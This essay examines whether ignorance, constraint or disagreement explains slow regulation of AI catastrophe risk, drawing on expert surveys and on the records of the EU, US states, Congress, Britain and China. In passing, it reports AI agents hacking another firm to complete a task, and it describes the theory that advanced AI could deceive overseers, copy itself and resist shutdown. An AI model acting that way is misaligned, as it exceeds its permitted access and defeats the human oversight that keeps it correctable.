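# Do political leaders understand the risk of AI catastrophe, and does ignorance or constraint explain slow regulation?

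## What would it mean for a leader to understand the risk, or to be prevented from acting?

AI catastrophe risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Three years later, the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. In September 2026, the news site Common Dreams quoted JB Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who asked why Congress was not listening. Branch listed missing measures, including safety standards for AI companies and an agency able to investigate serious incidents.

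People explain slow regulation in three ways. On the ignorance explanation, leaders do not know about or understand the risk. On the constraint explanation, they accept the risk, but something prevents or deters them from acting on it. On the disagreement explanation, they know the arguments but reject them or rank other dangers higher. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and choosing between the explanations requires first settling what the danger is supposed to be and what it would take to understand it.

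### How advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

Misuse, the simpler route to catastrophe, happens when an AI system does what a dangerous user wants. Many people who would like to do enormous harm lack the skill, and a capable system could supply it. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and the crippling of critical infrastructure among the things AI could make easier.

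Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending harm, because a system pursuing a goal may take steps that no one asked for. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes how some 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) at OpenAI hacked into another firm that summer to solve a problem. In theory, systems with very different goals all have reason to keep running, gain resources and avoid interference, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. If a system with these aims were also more capable than its overseers, it could deceive them, copy itself and resist attempts to switch it off.

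AI self-improvement could make either route worse. AI systems already help to build their successors, and the fear is that this process will advance beyond human understanding and produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) and joined its board in September 2026. He expects people to lose control of a superintelligence permanently if they build one without better alignment than they have now. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of this in the very near term.

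Each step in the argument has its critics. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper, challenges recent versions of the argument that AI systems will seek power, and calls for stronger support for a worry that already influences policy. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) grants that some systems can propose and test changes to themselves, but denies that this demonstrates a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Optimists described in the Los Angeles Times add that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and run things in the physical world, and that earlier doomsday scenarios, such as the Y2K bug, were averted because people fixed problems as they emerged. But those people were acting on a warning, and fixing problems as they emerge works only if the first serious failure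 leaves someone able to repair it.

### How far the experts disagree

Some of the highest estimates of the risk come from people who build AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% when he backed Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest. According to Axios, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go very badly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects similar remarks, including a description of superintelligence by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Cynics suspect that the largest companies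 talk this way to attract rules that would keep out smaller rivals. Samuel Marks of Anthropic says instead that developers believe the technology could cause extinction, but carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible competitors would otherwise get there first.

Surveys also cover less famous researchers. AI Impacts, a research organisation, has polled authors at leading AI venues four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5%. The fourth survey dates from December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, reports that the median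 had risen to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. About a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more.

The median is poor evidence of the true probability, but better evidence that the worry extends well beyond a few insiders. Only about one in ten of the people invited replied to the fourth round, and staff of the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to. Some researchers object to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI, declined to take part in the third round because many questions presupposed the outlook of those who fear extinction. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he doubted most respondents were doing careful risk analysis. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it matters whether researchers share the concern, and that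 at least one survey should ask.

Other studies ask about different events, and their figures do not line up.

- The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked an expert panel in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.
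- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A financial loss above $100 billion counted as catastrophic, however, and that falls a long way short of mass death.
- In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a project that brought 22 opponents together, the worried specialists put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly people with outstanding records as forecasters, said 0.12%.

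The last gap is more than a hundredfold, even though the people being compared had all thought about the question. A legislator who consults qualified people could therefore end up with almost any estimate, and a low one doesn't prove that the legislator failed to listen.

### Five steps between a warning and a law

Before a warning can become a law through the work of one politician, that politician has to pass five points.

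1. Having heard of the risk: knowing that serious people warn of it.
2. Understanding the argument: being able to explain, say, why a system that nobody designed to be hostile might resist being switched off.
3. Accepting it: believing that the danger is real and large enough to matter.
4. Giving it priority: spending time, favours or popularity on it that could have gone to something else.
5. Being able to act: holding an office, or commanding the votes, that can turn the wish into a rule.

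The complaint that "leaders don't understand" can refer to any of the first three. One minister may never have heard of loss of control, another may think the worry is about robots that hate people, and a third may be able to state the argument correctly but think it false. A newspaper article would inform the first, and a good briefing would correct the second. The third may be right, and if he is wrong, he needs better evidence. Calling him ignorant assumes that the argument is true, which is the point in dispute.

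Campaigners have drawn up their own lists of stages. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes a policymaker going from aware to convinced, then to engaged and finally to champion. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, an essay from the campaign group ControlAI, lists attention, information, persuasion and action. Both follow one person's state of mind. The list above has a fifth step because a convinced champion may still lack the votes.

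People sometimes accept a conclusion about AI risk before they understand the argument for it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Yet 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the concept predicts. A politician can likewise accept a conclusion on trust. That may be enough to decide a vote, but a lobbyist's counter-argument is likely to sway such a politician more easily than one who understands the reasoning.

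Even among researchers, there is a similar gap between accepting the risk and making it a priority. A researcher can think a 10% chance of disaster is plausible and still spend the working day on something else. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 83% said AI that makes false information easier to spread was cause for substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study that asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about their main worry, and only 3% named existential risk.

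### What each explanation predicts

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps chains of reasoning in debates about AI risk, describes the ignorance explanation as its supporters present it. They argue that political leaders often do not understand AI and its dangers, and that good governance requires technical understanding, so people from the technology world must help to design the rules. ControlAI works on a similar theory. Its staff brief politicians in person, and García Martínez draws lessons from the meetings in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

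If ignorance is the main reason for delay, informing lawmakers should change what they do. Legislators briefed on the risk should later vote differently from similar colleagues who were not. A signature on a letter is weaker evidence than a vote, because a legislator risks less by signing. Parliaments whose members learned of the risk early should also have legislated early.

Field ran a small version of this test on experts. Those less familiar with instrumental convergence were more likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, which fits the ignorance explanation. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The causation may run the other way, since people who are already worried read more about the subject. Field also gave participants a five-minute reading, which hardly changed their views. This is evidence against quick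 persuasion, but it doesn't show what repeated meetings might do.

Other accounts support the constraint explanation. In the discussion of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an advocate who had talked with Republican congressional staff in 2025 reported that the staff were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to learn the Trump administration's position. Constraints can also be international. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes those who race towards superintelligence while fearing it as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each might prefer that everyone slow down but none wants to slow down alone.

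If constraint is the main cause of slow regulation, we would expect politicians to voice concerns in private that they don't voice in public, and to speak more freely once they retire. We would also expect bills with majority support to die without a vote. And when an obstacle goes away, for instance because a party leader gives permission, action should follow quickly without anyone learning anything new about AI.

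People who hold the disagreement explanation think politicians mean what they say. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes a race with China to build AI of human level or above, but first sets out the argument for one, which is that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building such AI before authoritarian ones do. The US government's AI Action Plan calls winning the race imperative. On this view, a rule that slows American companies increases the danger that matters most, which is that China wins. Even people who accept the risk of catastrophe can disagree about policy. When the fourth AI Impacts survey asked researchers which global pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than the present pace and 34% chose slower. In a newer survey that Sandle (2026) describes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*,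 more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though the questions differ too much to show a trend.

If disagreement is the main cause, informed leaders should give the same reasons in public and in private, and before and after a briefing. They should change their minds when the facts behind those reasons change. For example, a verifiable agreement with China should weaken a senator's opposition to regulation if the real reason for it is the race with China. If the agreement makes no difference, the race was probably an excuse. A leader who says nothing and does nothing is the hardest to classify, because ignorance, constraint and disagreement explain that behavior equally well.

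### An invented example

To illustrate how the steps combine, using invented numbers, suppose that 40% of the 535 members of the US Congress understand the argument, half of those accept it, and half of those who accept it give it priority. That leaves about 54 members. A contested bill usually needs 278 votes: 218 in the House of Representatives and 60 in the Senate, where 60 votes are needed to end debate.

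| Change | Understand | Accept | Give priority | Members left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 50% | 54 |
| All members understand | 100% | 50% | 50% | 134 |
| All who understand accept | 40% | 100% | 50% | 107 |
| All who accept give priority | 40% | 50% | 100% | 107 |
| Acceptance and priority both complete | 40% | 100% | 100% | 214 |
| Understanding and acceptance both complete | 100% | 100% | 50% | 268 |
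| Understanding and priority both complete | 100% | 50% | 100% | 268 |

Teaching everyone about the risk would add more votes than any other single change, because understanding is the lowest of the three rates, but the bill would still fall 144 votes short. Even raising two of the rates to 100% would not pass it. If all three rates were equal, each would have to reach about 80% for the bill to pass.

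The multiplication also assumes that newly informed members would accept the argument as often as those who sought it out. If only a quarter of the newly informed did, there would be about 94 supporters instead of 134 once every member understood it. The calculation is just as likely to be too pessimistic, because members often vote for bills they care little about when a party leader asks them to or a colleague will return the favour. A bill can therefore pass with far fewer than 278 convinced members.

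At the fifth step, a bill with 278 supporters fails if 230 of them sit in the House and 48 in the Senate. It also fails if each chamber has enough supporters but the leaders of either one never schedule a vote, however well the other members understand the risk.

### Why the explanations overlap

The steps that the table lists separately affect one another in practice. For example, a legislator whose week goes to fundraising, constituents and other bills may never read about loss of control. In that case, lack of time causes the ignorance, and one briefing will do little if the following weeks are just as full.

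Incentives can also shape belief. A politician whose party or district gains from the AI industry has a motive to find the sceptics convincing, and because expert estimates of the risk run from near zero to 99%, they can find a credentialled expert to support whichever view is convenient. Such a politician may be sincere, and would pass the test of saying the same thing in private as in public. A change of mind that follows a change of incentives, without new evidence, might reveal the influence.

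*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, reports that industry witnesses repeatedly suggested that the development of AI was unavoidable, and that senators took up the idea. Senator Richard Blumenthal still treated a halt as impossible, although he knew that various experts had called for one. Two witnesses at the hearings, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter in 2023 that asked for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Blumenthal's case is hard to classify, because his view that nothing could stop the technology might be a correct report of a constraint, a considered disagreement with the experts, or a mistake he picked up from people who had an interest in his believing it.

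## How slow has regulation been?

Regulation has hardly been delayed in some places, so all three explanations apply only to the others. By December 2026 the European Union could fine a company for neglecting the risk of losing control of its models, and at least three American states had safety laws for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The US Congress had passed nothing similar. Britain, which hosted the first international summit on the subject in 2023, still lacked the law that its governing party had promised in 2024.

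The months in the table run from May 2023, the date of the one-sentence statement on extinction. Other starting dates are defensible, and the choice greatly affects whether regulation looks slow.

| Date | Place | Step | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | China | Rules on public generative AI services take effect | 3 |
| October 2023 | US | President Biden orders makers of the largest models to report safety tests (President Trump revokes the order in January 2025) | 5 |
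| August 2024 | EU | AI Act enters into force | 14 |
| September 2024 | California | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | 16 |
| August 2025 | EU | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | 26 |
| September 2025 | California | Newsom signs SB 53 | 28 |
| December 2025 | New York | Governor Hochul signs the RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | 31 |
| August 2026 | EU | Commission gains power to investigate and fine model makers | 38 |
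| By September 2026 | Illinois | State has a frontier safety law, SB 315 | under 40 |
| December 2026 | UK, US Congress | No frontier AI statute | 42 and counting |

### The European Union

The EU looks faster in the table than it was. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law for uses of AI such as screening job applicants. Lawmakers added most of the duties for general-purpose models to a bill already in progress, largely after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued unsuccessfully for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on those models.

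The EU AI Act does cover catastrophic risk. Makers of the most advanced models must address large-scale harms that include chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For the first year, however, nobody could punish a company that ignored these duties, because the Commission gained its powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It can now fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and restrict a model's access to the market. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Before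 the end of August the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes as a preliminary step before any proceedings. In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in 2026, is weak evidence that Europe has delayed regulating catastrophic AI risk, though critics cite it as a retreat. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. But "high-risk" here means uses such as hiring or medical devices, and the dates for the duties on frontier models did not change. The Commission said it postponed the rules because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.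 The Financial Times also reported pressure from large technology firms and the Trump administration.

### American states and Washington

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut those models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it selected models by cost and size, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Press coverage focused on opposition from technology companies, investors and California members of Congress, and on fears for the state's AI industry.

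Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It has no shutdown requirement. An expert group that Newsom convened after the veto had recommended transparency rules, so he may have learned something from it. The bill was also much easier for companies to accept. In 2026 he signed two more laws, which set up independent assessors and a register of AI auditors, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029. Neither restores the shutdown requirement from SB 1047 (LaCasse 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

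New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it six months later, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. She presented the amended act as a common standard for the leading technology states. Press reports described heavy lobbying by industry for a weaker text.

The only binding federal measure was Biden's order, which lasted fifteen months. Trump's administration treated such rules as barriers to American leadership in AI. In December 2025, Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, citing competition with China (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The same White House could move quickly when it wanted to. In June 2026, it asked developers to submit new models for voluntary review and imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public.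 The Commerce Department lifted the controls by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Congress has moved more slowly and done less. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill in June 2026. One part would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire outside auditors. The draft counted a risk as catastrophic if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That threshold is far below extinction, so a legislator could support the bill without believing that AI could cause extinction.

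The draft would have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill, so its drafters split it into 11 bills. By mid-September none had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that month that AI legislation could not be rushed (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). In early December lawmakers still had not agreed on the core ideas of a bill, or on whether it should preempt (override) state laws (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). By then, the companies had signed a voluntary accord with Trump.

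### China

China was the first of these governments to impose binding rules on chatbot makers. Its rules for public generative AI services took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, and providers whose services could sway public opinion had to pass a security assessment. The rules mainly target content, such as output that endangers state power or social stability. Later measures require labels on AI-generated material. Chinese government frameworks on AI safety discuss loss of control, but they are non-binding guidance.

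China's State Council included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its plan for 2025. Outside analysts usually attribute the omission to a wish not to burden an industry that competes with America's. China was quick to regulate the danger its leaders cared about most, but it has no statute on AI catastrophe comparable to the EU's.

### Britain's missing bill

British ministers have explained the absence of a law differently at almost every stage. In November 2023, a week after the Bletchley Park summit, the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, told MPs that the government would have to legislate eventually but needed to understand the risks properly first. She said that a law would take about a year and the next models would arrive within six months, so an agreement with companies on testing would be quicker. The Independent reported the exchange in *Government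 not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary*. Greg Clark, a member of Donelan's party who chaired the Commons science committee, had wanted a short bill at once. He warned that another chance to legislate would probably not come before 2025, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions*.

Labour won power in July 2024 with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Nover's *From Sunak to Starmer* reports that the new government was expected to announce a bill that month in the King's Speech, which lists a government's planned laws, but dropped the bill from the speech at the last minute for undisclosed reasons. The speech included only a general intention to legislate. In January 2025 the government told Parliament that AI-specific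 legislation was required and that a consultation would follow shortly, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

Within weeks the plan slipped to the summer. The bill would have made companies hand over models to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests them. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributed the delay to fear of a backlash from the new American administration, and TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* traced that account to anonymous Labour sources. The timing fits, since Trump had just taken office and his vice-president had attacked European regulation in a speech in Paris, but ministers did not give this reason in public. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, later spoke of a broader bill that would also cover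 copyright, which delayed the legislation by at least another year, according to Tech Monitor.

Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) reports that by December 2025 Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed there would be no bill. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour supporter of a ban on superintelligence blamed "competing priorities". The King's Speech of May 2026 announced 37 bills but no new AI regulation.

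In June 2026 a Conservative peer, Lord Harper, asked why the government had changed its mind. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that AI is a general-purpose technology and that each sector's regulators understand its risks best, so the government prefers to regulate AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This is a good argument against having one regulator for every use of AI, but Labour had promised a law for the few companies that build the strongest models. AI was just as general-purpose in 2024, so that does not explain the change. Regulation at the point of use also comes too late for some of the dangers. A month after the debate, OpenAI's agents hacked another firm during a test.

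The government has since changed its tone. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", and that a critic at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power and no timetable. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, issued in December, sets out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for an international agreement and commits the government to a cybersecurity bill, but does not mention a law on frontier models.

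### Slow compared with what?

Every legislature is slow compared with AI. If Donelan was right that a new generation of models arrives every six months, then a bill that takes a year spans two generations, and about six have passed since she spoke. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models in two and a half years, or roughly one a month. Burnham told MPs that more AI-assisted cyberattacks were reported in November 2026 than in the previous six months, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Reports of attacks depend on detection and on how many people misuse AI, so they are only a rough sign of what the models can do. These figures are a reason to write laws that an agency can update without a new vote. They don't help much in deciding whether ignorance or constraint explains slow regulation, because a fully informed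 parliament would fall behind too.

By the ordinary standards of lawmaking, the record is respectable. *UK online safety rules outpaced by AI, may need yearly review* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports Kendall saying that Britain's Online Safety Act had taken eight years from the first idea to July 2026, which she called "unacceptably slow". SB 53 became law in California 28 months after the extinction statement. Three and a half years without a federal statute is unremarkable for Congress. If the alarm is dated from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, California took eleven years and Washington has gone more than twelve without a statute.

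A third view is that rules would be premature, in which case some of the delay is good judgement. Donelan and Newsom both said something close to this, and the Omnibus supports it a little, because the EU had to postpone rules it had written before the standards existed. But if ministers are waiting to learn, they should act once they have learned enough, and the British government did not act after saying in January 2025 that it had reached that point.

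### Ozone and climate

People often compare two environmental cases to judge how fast governments can respond to a scientific warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but progress then stalled for several years. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve CFC use by the end of the century.

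The treaty came thirteen years after the hypothesis but only 28 months after the ozone hole was reported. Governments signed before scientists had settled what caused the hole, so they did not need certainty. But they had a dramatic observation, and industry was changing sides. DuPont, the largest producer, came out for international limits in 1986, when substitutes looked feasible. Because the two came so close together, we can't tell which mattered more. The case does suggest that what leaders knew in 1974 was enough for a partial ban in one country but not for a treaty.

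Warnings about climate change reached political leaders earlier. President Lyndon Johnson mentioned rising carbon dioxide in a message to Congress in February 1965, and that November his science advisers sent him a report with an appendix on it. The appendix discussed scattering reflective particles over the oceans to offset the warming, but did not propose burning less fuel. In 1979, a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The first climate treaty was adopted in 1992 and contained no binding emissions cuts.

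Historians and journalists disagree about why the 1980s produced no firmer action on climate change. Nathaniel Rich argued in *Losing Earth* (2018) that the decade offered a real opportunity, with some Republicans receptive and oil companies not yet organised in opposition, and that people failed because they will not sacrifice present comfort for a distant future. Naomi Klein replied that free-market politics was then at its height and left no room for the necessary controls. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), stressed the role of a small group of politically connected scientists who made the evidence look weaker than it was. One of their examples is a 1983 National Academy report by a committee that William Nierenberg chaired. His son and two co-authors have defended the report as a fair statement of the committee's views.

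None of them thinks the warnings failed to reach leaders. Rich argues that leaders gave the problem low priority, and Klein argues that their political ideology ruled out the remedy. Oreskes and Conway's account is harder to classify, because a president who has received the warning still misunderstands the risk if someone with an interest in delay persuades him that the science is unsettled. Climate policy is therefore evidence against the idea that informing leaders is enough, but not against every version of the ignorance explanation. Two cases are also very few, and an appendix in a report to Johnson is poor evidence that he understood it.

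### Same information, different speeds

Officials in Brussels, Sacramento, London and Washington could all read the same papers and public warnings, but they moved at very different speeds. Ignorance is least convincing as an explanation for Britain. The British government had better information than almost any other, from an institute that tests models before release, yet it has no law on frontier AI. The EU committed itself to one in 2023, before its AI Office existed. If governments were slow mainly because they lacked information, we would expect Britain to have legislated first.

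The comparison is less damaging than it looks, partly because an institute can know things that a prime minister does not. Burnham told MPs in the same session that Narayan had raised everyone's understanding of the issues far beyond where it had been a few months before. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times describing the prime minister's own learning curve as "steep". He had taken office only in July, which suggests that a government can lose understanding when its leaders change, even if its experts stay. The governments that regulated faster were also not necessarily better informed about AI catastrophe, since the EU had a product-safety bill to build on and China was protecting political control.

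Following the same people over time is more informative. In 2024 Newsom accepted that catastrophic risk called for action but vetoed a bill, and a year later he signed a milder one. Keir Starmer's government said in January 2025 that binding rules were required, and it left office eighteen months later without publishing a bill. Ignorance that a law was needed can't explain the failure to publish one, unless the ministers who approved the statement didn't understand it. Fear of Washington or a change of mind could explain it, but the anonymous briefings provide too little evidence to tell which.

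The comparison is much less conclusive for Congress, because it shows that the information was available but not how many of the 535 members had taken it in.

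## What do heads of government say about the risk?

By the end of 2026, the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and the European Union had all spoken publicly about human extinction from AI or about keeping AI under human control. Donald Trump mentioned extinction only to dismiss it, but he had plainly heard the warning. The simplest ignorance explanation, that the warning never reaches leaders, is therefore wrong. It is much harder to tell from public statements whether leaders understand or accept the argument. Few have explained why people might lose control of an AI system. British leaders have come closest, but Britain still has no law on frontier AI.

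### Donald Trump

In February 2024, while campaigning to return to office, Trump told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". The danger he described was impersonation, and his example was a fake recording in which he seemed to promote someone's product.

On 10 September 2026, in the week of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He was concerned that the United States would be in a very bad position if it did not "win AI", and he put its lead over China at about a year. CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reports that three days later he also questioned the motives of the people raising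 the alarm.

The next day he wrote on his social network that the only control or "guardrails" AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". According to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026), he argued that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", and had used it to stop Anthropic's Amodei from doing bad things. He also wrote "Whoever wins AI, wins", and claimed that a "SICK conspiracy" was under way against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it.

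The claim about existing powers has some support, since in June his administration made Anthropic withdraw two models from the public without any new law. But officials can act against a dangerous model only if they know about it, and no US federal statute requires frontier AI companies to report what their own tests find. The other reasons don't address the danger, so the post doesn't show whether he understood the argument that people could lose control of AI and rejected it, or never encountered it.

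Trump's statements are harder to interpret because he and his officials use "superintelligence", or the initials SI, for AI in general. At the United Nations on 22 September he said that AI should be called "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes intelligence fake". According to the Hindustan Times, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that Americans had "just invented SI". When he says that superintelligence has arrived and is amazing, he may only be praising chatbots.

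His tone had changed by that November speech, which he gave on the 19th at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. "It's super intelligence, but we have to watch it," he said, calling the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", while the Hindustan Times prints "robust regulation". Only Yonhap's wording would leave room for him to sign a strong American law.

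Back in Washington the next day, Trump told reporters that the problem with superintelligence was that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "some joint guardrails". In an NBC interview reported by HuffPost Greece, he described the guardrails as at least minimal. Asked what minimal meant, he said that he and Xi had not gone into definitions. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told Fox News he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

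In ten weeks Trump went from wanting no guardrails except himself to announcing some with China. He may have learned something in between, but he never said what the bad elements were, and he did not take back his answer about extinction. He also had other reasons to change his position. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) mentions technology outages that led him to replace the White House cyber director, and midterm voters in both parties who opposed the unchecked building of data centres. An agreement with Xi also removes part of his own objection, because a rule that binds both countries would take away less of America's lead. He said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference, so his order of priorities seems not to have changed.

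### JD Vance

Vice-President JD Vance has shown more familiarity with the argument than Trump has. In February 2025 he told the AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Three months later, he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by a former OpenAI researcher and several co-authors. In one of its two endings, AI systems that have deceived their makers kill almost everyone. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if such a danger appeared. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on.

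In September 2026 Vance sounded both more uneasy about AI and more dismissive of the risk of catastrophe. Early in the month he spoke of "spiritual dark energy" around the technology, as reported by Lotz (2026), in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*. On the 14th he told the New York Post that he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life. He worried far more about the slow erosion of privacy than about robots taking over and killing people, according to a Romanian account of the interview by Arvinte (2026), in *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea*. He also distrusted the companies that were asking for regulation. Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, reports that he called their request a "Trojan horse", and in the Post interview he asked whether they wanted rules that would shield them from competition law.

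At the end of the month, around the time Trump and the AI companies signed their voluntary accord, Vance rejected the idea that AI could become Skynet, the machine that seizes nuclear weapons in the *Terminator* films. He said in the same remarks that frontier models already posed serious cybersecurity risks, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). By December he was talking about inequality. He told an audience at Samford University that robots would not take every job but could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Вэнс* (in Russian).

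Vance had read a detailed version of the argument for loss of control, which requires neither robots nor malice, so his talk of Skynet and killer robots may not mean that he misunderstands it. He may have been using an image that voters know. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, regards his half-sceptical manner as an act, and as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. Even if Galbraith is right about the motive, Vance has fairly consistently ranked other dangers higher, including loss of privacy, inequality, cyberattacks and Chinese dominance. That fits disagreement better than ignorance.

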